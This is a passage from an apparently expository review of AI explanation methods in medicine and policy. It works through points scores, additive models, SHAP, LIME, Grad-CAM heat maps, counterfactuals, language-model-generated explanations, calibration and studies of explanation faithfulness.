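Analysts can partly check the method by shuffling the data, which should bring the estimated effect close to zero. When Rehill and Biddle randomly shuffled years of education among the people in the data, the estimate fell to $9. When they shuffled incomes instead, it was −$716, with a standard error of $535. That is still compatible with zero, although they took it as a sign that one of the two background models fitted less well. Such tests can reveal faulty modelling but not a missing variable such as ambition, because shuffling also breaks that variable's link with education.

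Explaining how the effect varies between people proved harder. Rehill and Biddle first tried SHAP, the feature-attribution method behind Sibyl's most popular display. The results suggested that men, and people whose parents had high-status jobs, gained more from education. But it isn't clear that SHAP is valid for a causal forest, and it produces a separate explanation for every person, which is too much for a policymaker to absorb. The attributions also don't show that having parents in high-status jobs causes the larger gain.

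They also tried replacing the forest with something simpler. A single decision tree would be easy to read, but its estimates differed from the full forest's by more than 50% on average. A linear summary was more useful. It suggested, for example, that women gained about $2,950 less than men from each extra year. But a linear summary misses any pattern that isn't a straight line, so an effect that rises and then falls with age could look like no effect.

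Rehill and Biddle point out that policymakers can act only on what they have understood. If a minister relies entirely on the linear summary, a critic who wants to know why the minister chose the policy needs to examine only the summary, not the forest. That seems right for the minister's reasoning, but a critic who wants to know whether the policy will work also has to examine the underlying models, because their errors carry over into the summary.

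A policymaker evaluating a programme also needs to see how its effects differ between groups. A programme may do less for a linguistic minority because nobody offers it in their language, and that problem would remain if the analysis hid the difference. In a screening tool used to make decisions about individual families, by contrast, it would be a warning sign if scores differed because of ethnicity.

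### Getting from requirements to readable explanations

Developers may not provide what readers need, even when they know what it is. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar et al., 2025) tested whether written policies help them do so. The 124 participants were taking a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had already worked in the field. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations for a smartphone device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device would grade the disease from 0 to 4, and nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics or patients' homes.

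The researchers gave each participant one of six policies at random. Half of the policies were short statements requiring clear and accessible explanations, and half added a detailed list of requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Some policies said their purpose was to protect people's dignity, some said it was to help people work with the AI, and the rest stated no purpose.

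The researchers judged only 2% of the explanations to be clear and accessible to the people who would use them, and the longer policy did no better than the short one. The longer policy led more participants to mention details such as the device's limitations and how to report harm, but most still left them out. The stated purpose made almost no difference.

Abba Omar and colleagues expected a good explanation of an AI's grade for an eye image to say in plain language what the grade meant, that it might be wrong, and how to decide what to do next. Most of their participants said they were writing for doctors and nurses, and about half said patients. Yet 79% reported Cohen's kappa, a statistical measure of agreement that few patients will have heard of. Nearly all of them marked the parts of the image that had influenced the grade, often without saying how to read the marks. One printed the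 raw numbers for the top row of pixels.

The participants were also poor judges of their own writing. Of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, the researchers agreed with two. No nurses or patients read the explanations, so the 2% figure is based on the researchers' opinion. They admit that they may have been stricter than ordinary readers, but the gap is too wide for strictness alone to explain. The participants also had no training in eye disease and no contact with users, whereas a company making such a device would presumably have both. A policy can get developers to include an item, but they can't learn from it what a nurse will find confusing. The researchers recommend that developers interview users and try out their explanations on them.

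Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, propose involving users before anyone writes anything. They ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel of about 30 people, including health professionals, software developers, patients, carers and medical students. The panel began with open questions about AI, then sorted 18 kinds of disclosure by importance. In the next two workshops, panel members rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations, once before a short briefing on explanation methods and again after it. Lawyers then answered the panel's questions, and in the last workshop the panel voted on concrete proposals.

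The ability to ask for a human review of an automated decision ranked highest, with 84% calling it essential. Explaining the main factors behind an output, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence each got 68%. The panel wanted more transparency from AI systems that intervened more in care, with ratings rising from about 6.5 out of 10 for a public information chatbot to more than 7.7 for a system that recommends treatment. The briefing, which lasted 20 minutes at most, hardly changed these ratings, but longer training might have had more effect.

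Voting on concrete proposals gave the hospital information that a general survey would have missed. The panel accepted 79 of 151 proposals unchanged and sent most of the others back for discussion or changes. It rejected only a few, including a proposal to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. An outside expert might well have assumed everyone would want that record.

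The panel members were volunteers at one hospital, and they rated what they thought they would need, not what they had used. Bjelogrlic and colleagues therefore offer the method for others to copy and don't claim that the results apply elsewhere. They have yet to test whether disclosures chosen this way help anyone rely on AI more appropriately. The panel's first choice also creates work for operators, because automated decisions will often be reviewed by a doctor or nurse, who can't do this properly without knowing which information the system used and what it left out.

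## How are explanations of a model's output produced?

A nurse who reviews an automated decision needs to know which facts about the patient produced it. For some models, the nurse can read this directly from the model, because the whole calculation fits on a card or a few graphs. Other models need a post-hoc method, which usually works by varying the input and recording how the output changes.

### Points scores and additive models

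A points score is about as simple as an interpretable model gets. The operator adds up a few whole numbers and looks up the total in a table of risks. Doctors have scored newborns this way since 1952, with the Apgar score. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give this example, which estimates the chance that a breast lesion is malignant in patients who are having a biopsy:

| Feature | Points |
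|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Well-defined edge | −5 |
| Spiky edge | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

A 63-year-old with an irregular lesion and a well-defined edge scores 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, which the accompanying table converts to a risk of 50%. The table comes from a formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score + w₀) / m))

The fitting procedure sets the constants w₀ and m, which are −2 and about 3.3 here. The operator never needs the formula, and can work out without a calculator what would change the result. At 59, the same patient would score −1 and have a risk of 29%. The estimate jumps by 21 percentage points at 60 because the model uses a single cut-off for age, although a patient's actual risk doesn't change so abruptly.

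Good points are hard to find because rounding the weights of an ordinary weighted sum can ruin its predictions. For example, weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half the inputs drop out. Liu and colleagues' program first searches for a small set of inputs that predicts well with decimal weights, then collects other sets that do almost as well. It multiplies each set of weights by a range of constants and rounds the weights one at a time, up or down, whichever harms the predictions less.

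This produces a pool of scores that are about equally accurate but based on different reasons. A second score from the same data ignores oval shape and adds a point for being 45 or over. For a 63-year-old with an oval lesion and a well-defined edge, the first score gives a risk of 14% and the second 22%. Each score fully shows how its risk was calculated, but the data did not require choosing one over the other.

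Hospitals still adopt new points scores. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a collaboration with Massachusetts General Hospital to build one that predicts seizures in intensive care from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In January 2025, the University of Texas Medical Branch added 2HELPS2B, a score for the same purpose, to its electronic records. Patients get one point for previous seizures, one for each of four EEG patterns and two for a fifth. The treating doctor sees the total, the risk of a seizure and a recommended monitoring time, which is 12 hours for a score of 1.

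*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring of low-risk patients fell by 22.5%, but the study had no comparison group. Doctors still monitored patients with a score of 0 for 16 hours on average, although the recommended time for that score was one hour. Many of the longest recordings were of patients with brain injury after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery, a purpose the score was not designed for.

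An additive model keeps the idea of a sum but replaces each fixed number of points with a curve:

g(risk) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one input, such as age. The curve for age might stay flat until 50 and then climb. The function g usually converts the risk to log-odds, log(risk / (1 − risk)). An operator can look at a graph of each curve or a list of how much each curve contributed to one patient's prediction. The newer readable model that Caruana's team fitted to pneumonia records was of this kind.

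A common version is the explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a free software package. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that training fits a very small decision tree to one input at a time, cycling through all the inputs many times. Each tree makes only a small correction, so the order of the inputs hardly matters. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) notes that developers often shift each curve so that its average over the population is zero. A positive contribution then means that the patient's value for that input raises the risk more than the average patient's value does.

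The model can also include curves for pairs of inputs, for example to capture whether high lactate is more dangerous in older people. Banks are also interested in these models. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as a leading black-box method.

The contributions add up in log-odds, which few operators think in. A contribution of 0.7 doubles the odds, which would raise one patient's risk from 10% to 18% and another's from 40% to 57%. A display that shows "+0.7" for both patients is correct, but a doctor could easily read it as the same increase in risk.

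### Shapley values

Suppose that a hospital's model is too complex to read, and that it puts one patient's risk of dying at 34%. A reference patient with typical values has a risk of 10%. This patient differs from the reference in age and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. An analyst who wants to divide the 24-point difference between them can run the model on all four combinations:

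| Age | Lactate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 10% |
| This patient's | Reference | 16% |
| Reference | This patient's | 22% |
| This patient's | This patient's | 34% |

The division depends on which input the analyst changes first. If age goes first, it adds 6 points and lactate then adds 18. If lactate goes first, it adds 12 and age then adds 12. The Shapley value, which economists devised for sharing out the winnings of a group of players, is the average over the possible orders:

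age: (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points

lactate: (18 + 12) / 2 = 15 points

Together they make 24 points, the whole difference. With M inputs, the general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest don't, so the second bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half, so the example above uses a simple average.

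Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy three conditions. The attributions must sum to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. An absent input must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, whichever other inputs are present, that input's attribution must not fall.

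The number of combinations doubles with every extra input, so 18 inputs have 262,144. The software therefore runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates the rest, or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, the shortcut is to multiply each input's weight by the difference between this person's value and the average.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap, usually by substituting values from other patients' records and averaging the results. The common methods treat the inputs as independent, so they may combine one patient's pregnancy with another's age of 85 and run the model on a patient who could not exist.

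The operator normally sees a bar chart that starts at 10%, adds 9 percentage points for age and 15 for lactate, and ends at 34%. These numbers, which are easy to misread, describe how the model's output for this patient differs from its output for the reference.

SHAP values show how much each input contributed to the model's prediction, not whether that input affects the patient's outcome. A drug that lowered lactate without treating whatever was depriving the tissues of oxygen might not improve the patient's chances. For a model trained on the pneumonia data, a SHAP chart would have shown asthma reducing the predicted risk. The chart would have described the model accurately, but concluding from it that asthma protects patients would have been dangerous.

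If lactate were normal, the predicted risk would fall by 18 points, from 34% to 16% according to the table, not by 15. Age and lactate together add 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley calculation gives 3 of those points to each, but the chart doesn't show that any points were split.

The attributions also depend on the reference. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that a clinical value such as blood pressure matters only because it differs from a typical one, so somebody has to decide what is typical. If the reference patient were as old as this one, the starting risk would be 16%, age would get nothing and lactate would get all 18 remaining points. Neither chart is wrong, but a doctor can't interpret either without knowing which reference the software used.

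Making these charts no longer requires programming. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added Shapley values to DashAI, free software for building models through menus. Twenty people tested it, half of them new to machine learning, and 16 produced and analysed an explanation of a single prediction.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME also gives each input a number, but gets there by fitting a small, readable model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any kind of model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a document, and runs the complex model on each. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it looks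 for the weighted sum g, with a limited number of inputs, that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Each z is an altered copy of the input, f(z) is the complex model's output for that copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight, based on how close it is to the original. The explanation is the set of weights inside the simple model g.

LIME's result can differ from the Shapley values, as it does for the hospital patient. Suppose the only copies are the four combinations in the table, with a closeness weight of 1 for the patient, ½ for each copy with one input changed and ¼ for the reference. The best-fitting sum gives age 10 points and lactate 16. It puts the patient's risk at 33.3% instead of 34%, and the reference patient's at 7.3% instead of 10%. The error is smaller for the patient because the patient has the largest weight. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular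 choice of weights makes this kind of fit reproduce the Shapley values, but LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and don't do this.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration of LIME, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" in green, as evidence for flu, and "no fatigue" in red, as evidence against. For images, LIME shows the patches that matter most and greys out the rest. An explanation made of patches can't convey some reasons, such as the sepia tint that leads a model to call photographs "retro".

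LIME is good at exposing absurd reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of the test messages right. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were about atheism. Even people with no knowledge of machine learning could see that this was a bad reason.

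LIME randomly alters copies of a patient's data, so running it twice on the same patient can produce different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such sources of uncertainty, but an operator cannot detect them from a single chart.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the regions of an X-ray that most influenced the output, since a separate number for each of the thousands or millions of pixels would be useless to a radiologist. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, image models that process a picture in layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image the network has detected some pattern. The early layers detect edges and textures, and the last ones detect patterns more like parts of objects.

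Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. For a chosen diagnosis, it calculates the gradient, meaning how much the diagnosis's score would change if the value in each grid cell rose slightly. The average gradient over a map becomes that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. The program then adds up the maps using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

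heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

If only two maps matter, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where the maps have values of 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 and shows up as warm. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which is set to zero, so the cell stays blank. A blank area may therefore contain nothing relevant or evidence against the diagnosis, and the two look the same in the picture.

The radiologist sees the X-ray with, say, a red glow over the lower left lung and the word "pneumonia". The glow is drawn from a grid that, in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, has only 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers about half a percent of the image. The software enlarges and smooths the grid, which makes the glow look more precise than it is. The map also shows only which parts of the image influenced the output. If the red area contains both a cloudy patch of lung and a tube that a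 nurse inserted, the radiologist can't tell from the map which one the network responded to.

Each map also applies to only one diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, in which the map for each label covers the matching animal. A radiologist who wants to know why the network preferred pneumonia to heart failure would need at least the maps for both diagnoses.

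### Similar cases

To produce an example-based explanation, a program describes each case as a list of numbers, calculates the distance between the new case and every old one, and displays the closest old cases and their outcomes. For the hospital patient, it might show that 7 of the 20 most similar patients died. That is 35%, close to the model's 34%, but the match isn't strong confirmation because, with only 20 patients, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 15% and 59%.

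Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. If the program compares the raw records, it may pick patients of the same age and sex whom the model treats quite differently because the model relies on lactate. Those cases provide useful background but don't explain the output. For neural networks, developers can instead compare the numbers in one of the model's later layers. The program then finds cases that the network represents similarly, though a doctor may not see the resemblance.

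In a thesis on explanation screens for non-experts, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) used examples to let people explore how a model had set a car insurance price. Examples are better suited to this than to child-welfare screening, where the Colorado screeners objected to them.

### Counterfactuals

Suppose the hospital's software raises an alert when the predicted risk reaches 20%, and a doctor wants a counterfactual explanation of this patient's alert. With lactate at its reference value, the risk would be 16%, so there would have been no alert. With age at its reference value, the risk would still be 22%. The doctor would read something like "This alert would not have appeared if lactate had been normal." A finer search might find a smaller change, to a lactate level between this patient's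 and the normal one, that would also bring the risk below 20%.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turned this into a general method. The program searches for an altered case x′ that makes the following quantity small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises outputs far from the target y′, which might be a risk of just under 20%. The second is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points, and each different solution it finds can be used as an explanation.

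The explanation depends on how the search measures the distance between the original inputs and the changed ones. The paper's example is a neural network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With ordinary squared distance, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which don't exist. The paper recommends dividing each change by how much that input typically varies and adding up the results. This measure favours explanations that change one or two inputs a lot over ones that change everything slightly. With it, the first student's explanation was that an entrance score of 34 instead of 39 would have given an average predicted grade.

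For the Black students, the same search changed their race as well as their score, which exposed a bias in the network. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no influence.

The same paper generated counterfactual explanations for a model of diabetes risk. One was that a woman's score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3. Patients and doctors may mistake this for medical advice. The search changes insulin while holding weight, glucose and everything else fixed, although in a real body they change together. The paper argues that counterfactuals are still useful for checking whether the data were right and for challenging a decision, because neither requires a model of cause and effect. It accepts that experts might need such a model to choose a treatment.

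A search for counterfactuals can also find a tiny, meaningless change. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people barely notice and still get a neural network to classify it as something else. The altered image is technically a counterfactual, but it would not help a radiologist understand the original classification.

### Turning numbers into sentences

The oldest way to put an explanation into words is to fill in a template, such as "The most important factor was ___, which raised the risk by ___." Templates are predictable but stiff. Developers now often use a language model instead, which is an AI system trained on text to respond in ordinary language. The model's ability to write a truthful explanation depends on the information developers give it.

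*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model the inputs with the largest Shapley values as triples of name, value and contribution, which for the hospital patient might be (lactate, 4.9, +15) and (age, 81, +9). The prompt also states what the original model predicts and how to read the triples, and it can include a few human-written explanations in the desired style. The language model might then write, "High lactate raises this patient's predicted risk by about 15 points, and an age of 81 adds another 9." A language model then grades the text for accuracy, completeness and style in a second request. If the grade is too low, the operator gets the ordinary chart instead.

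Such text can be a list or a story. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, prefer stories and explain one loan application both ways. The list ranks five inputs with their scores. The story describes how the size of the loan counted against the applicant, being 22 pulled the assessment back, and smaller factors settled it. The story is more pleasant to read, but it puts the inputs in a sequence that the attribution scores don't contain.

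Other developers give the language model extra material. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) combines the Shapley values for a heart-failure patient with the clinical notes, a medical terminology and a list of danger thresholds. The model's closing paragraph reads much like a doctor's summary: poor kidney results and low oxygen raise the patient's risk, so staff should watch the fluid balance and support breathing. The prompt forbids any mention of attribution scores. A doctor reading that paragraph alone can't tell which facts moved the prediction and which came from the notes or from general medical knowledge. A smaller language model that the team tried sometimes stated that patients were on drugs they had never received.

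A language model may also fill gaps with guesses. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o to SHAP charts for general readers. In a liver-disease example, GPT-4o wrote that cholesterol's role suggested it "might have some correlation with liver health", which does little more than restate the chart.

The riskiest approach is to give a language model only the patient's data and the prediction, and ask it for the reasons. The language model then has no information about what the predictive model computed, and can only suggest why a patient like this might be at risk. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a small language model and compared 14 of its explanations with the Shapley values. Half of the explanations named none of the three most important inputs by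 Shapley value. Larger models know more medicine, but they would still lack information about what the predictive model computed.

Zhu and colleagues also found that 81.5% of their test records had no lactate measurement. They recommend telling the reader when a value is missing, because fluent text can sound more certain than the data allow. Bar charts can also seem too certain. Many developers replace a missing value with the median of the other patients, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did for their numerical inputs, so an explanation may cite a lactate value that nobody measured.

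Automatic checks can catch some mismatches between a written explanation and the attributions it describes. *RaX-Crash* (2025), a system that predicts how serious the injuries in a city's road crashes will be, counts an explanation as aligned if it mentions at least two of the three inputs with the largest Shapley values. This check doesn't test whether the attributions match the model.

How best to present explanations to clinicians is still undecided. In *CHiRPE* (2026), which analyses interview transcripts, clinicians rated seven ways of presenting the results, including bars for single words, highlighted passages, selected sentences and a short clinical narrative.

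### Confidence scores and calibration

Most systems display a number with their output, such as "34% risk" or "pneumonia, 92%". It gives no reasons, but operators use it to decide how seriously to take the output. The number is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. Of all the patients whom the model puts at 34%, about 34% should die:

P(event | score = p) = p

Developers check whether a score's stated risk is accurate by grouping past cases with similar scores and counting what happened in each group. The 2HELPS2B seizure score, for example, attaches a risk of about 12% to a total of 1. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at 218 recordings with that total from a hospital in Taiwan, and seizures followed 26 of them (11.9%). The two figures nearly match, but with 218 recordings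 the true rate could be from about 8% to 17%. This is also a loose test because the recordings lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and the score's designers intended it for longer ones.

Good accuracy figures don't guarantee calibration. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. But the hospital patient's predicted risk would drop from 34% to 17%, below the 20% threshold, and the alert wouldn't appear. If a network is right only 80% of the time when it outputs 92%, developers can fit a correction to past cases and display 80% instead. The correction may stop working when the software moves to a hospital with different patients.

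Calibration is measured across groups of patients. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average death rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help clinicians tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A predicted risk of 34% can be right on average but too high for one group of patients and too low for another. A score can also be calibrated for the wrong target, such as the cost of care in the algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied.

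### What each method needs, and how people misread it

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs from the model | Typical misreading by a non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | How did the total come about? | The model must itself be a short sum | "My risk jumped the day I turned 60" |
| Additive model | How does each input change the output across its range? | The model must itself be a sum of curves | "+0.7 means the same rise in risk for everyone" |
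| Shapley values | How much of the difference from a reference case goes to each input? | Many runs of the model, plus reference data | "Lactate causes 15 points of this patient's risk" |
| LIME | Which inputs matter most in cases close to this one? | Many runs of the model on altered copies | "These weights hold for all patients" |
| Grad-CAM heat map | Which regions of the image raised the score for this diagnosis? | Access to the network's inner layers and gradients | "The red area is the disease, and the rest is healthy" |
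| Similar cases | What happened to past cases like this one? | Past records, and ideally the model's inner layers | "This patient will turn out like those patients" |
| Counterfactual | What change would have led to a different output? | Many runs of the model, or its gradients, and a target output | "Lowering lactate will save the patient" |
| Text by a language model | What are the reasons, in plain words? | The output, and preferably attribution scores | "The software is describing its own reasoning" |
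| Confidence score | How often does the event happen at this score? | A numerical output and past cases with known results | "92% means it is almost certainly right about this patient" |

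## Do the explanations describe what the model did?

Post-hoc explanations usually describe only part of what a model did, and some hardly describe it at all. Readers can also misunderstand the model even when the software has made no mistake.

The hospital patient from the earlier examples had a predicted risk of dying of 34%, against 10% for the reference patient. Shapley values attribute 9 points of the difference to age and 15 to lactate. An analyst could instead start from the hospital patient and change each input separately to its reference value. With the reference age, the risk falls to 22%, so age gets 12 points. With the reference lactate, it falls to 16%, so lactate gets 18. The analyst could also start from the reference patient and change one input at a time to the hospital patient's value.

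| Method | Age | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one input to the reference patient | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Shapley values | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Remove one input from the full prediction | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The model is the same in every row. Adding one input at a time leaves out the 6 extra points that come from age and lactate together, the Shapley calculation splits those points between the two inputs, and removing one input at a time counts them twice.

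All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. Age has a Shapley value of 9 points, but removing age has an effect of 12 points. A doctor who mistakes the Shapley value for the effect of removal has a plausible but false idea of the model.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is hard to measure because an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and the claim is unclear when the explanation is just a list of numbers. They show that any two of three common faithfulness scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They advise choosing the score that fits how the reader will use the explanation.

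### The reference patient and correlated inputs

Shapley values also depend on the reference. The official guidance on US credit denials, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss, gives two example methods for finding a lender's main reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. An income that is typical of all applicants but low for those who only just passed could be a reason for refusal under the second comparison but not the first. In medicine, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case.

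Correlated inputs are a harder problem. Suppose a model uses only lactate, and predicts a 30% risk when lactate is high and a 10% risk when it is normal. Half of the hospital's patients have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and the other half have neither. The average predicted risk is 20%, so a patient with both signs is 10 points above average.

The Shapley values depend on how the software fills in lactate when treating it as missing. If the software draws a value from all patients, lactate gets all 10 points and blood pressure gets none. If it draws only from patients with the same blood pressure, it always fills in a high value. Blood pressure alone then seems to predict the 30%, and the two inputs get 5 points each.

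The first answer describes the model correctly, but the software gets it by running the model on patients with low blood pressure and normal lactate, who don't exist in this hospital. The second answer uses only realistic patients but credits an input that the model doesn't use. A nurse who found that the blood pressure reading was wrong would conclude from the second answer that the risk score was wrong too, though correcting the reading wouldn't change the score.

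*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing inputs. The test screens showed all eight as the same kind of bar chart.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines how correlation also allows two models to make the same predictions while relying on different inputs. In the imaginary hospital, a model that used only blood pressure would give each patient the same risk as the model that uses only lactate. A faithful explanation of each model would name a different input, so a doctor could not learn from either explanation which sign matters more to the illness.

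### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

The best-known evidence of unfaithful explanations is about heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map that reflects its reasoning should change. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same throughout.

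The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that looked relevant. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. On a chest X-ray, such a map might outline the heart and ribs convincingly regardless of what the network had learned.

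*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test by using images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, so whether a method passes depends partly on the task.

Some developers of medical models now run the check themselves. Grad-CAM passed it on the three networks in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*. A newer method, LeGrad, did worse in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted disease for a third to two thirds of the images, but the maps still correlated above 0.93 with the originals. The maps did change once every layer was randomised. Passing the check is still a weak guarantee, because a map can depend on the model and highlight the wrong place.

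Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested more directly which parts of a chest X-ray influence AI systems' answers to written questions about it. They divided each image into squares, hid one square at a time and recorded how far the system's answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with the system's attention map, a heat map of how much weight it gave each part of the image while answering. For the basic version of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlation was about −0.10 on one set of X-rays and +0.06 on another, so the map was almost no help in identifying which regions affected the answer.

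Another system, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when given only the text of the question, without the X-ray. Any heat map over the X-ray would mislead a radiologist here by implying that the image mattered.

### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six popular methods to models trained on four datasets: criminal records, credit records, news articles and photographs. One of their measures compares the lists of the k most important inputs that two methods produce:

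agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) / k

If two lists of five share three inputs, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter version counts an input only if it has the same position on both lists. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the strict version. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

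Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had run into disagreements between explanation methods at work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Most of those surveyed had used explanation methods in their own work, so a ward nurse would have even less basis for choosing between conflicting explanations.

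Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the methods may be measuring different things, as they were for the hospital patient. Inconsistent results from a single method are harder to excuse. SHAP software commonly fills in missing inputs from a random sample of about 100 past cases, and a new sample can change the resulting numbers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times with different samples. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the top input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A better way of choosing the sample cut this to 32.0%. Other random steps in the software may also have contributed to the differences.

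On two smaller datasets, the top input stayed the same about 96–97% of the time. The numbers usually changed very little, but if the top two inputs have 8.1 and 8.0 points, a tiny change is enough to swap them, and an operator who reads only the order will see a different main reason. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much it varies.

### How intensive care clinicians respond to conflicting explanations

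Clinicians rarely notice these disagreements because their software normally displays a single explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians two explanations at once. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units in five Australian states and territories, for 45 to 60 minutes each. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven decision tool at work.

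The clinicians looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early-warning system. It showed two cases from real hospital records. Each case had a correct alert and two lists of three factors, with each list produced by a different explanation method. In the first case, the vital sign that set off the warning was at the top of one list and missing from the other. In the second, both lists included that sign but ranked it differently.

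The conflict didn't much bother the clinicians as long as the alert was right. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would have to find out what was wrong with the patient anyway. Three pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same clinical decision, though three also worried that ambiguous factors would cause confusion. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. One doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth".

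This is a sensible way to treat a correct alert, which serves its purpose once someone examines the patient. But both alerts were correct, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would respond to conflicting reasons for a false one. Clinicians would most need a faithful explanation when an alert is false, so they could see what caused the model's error.

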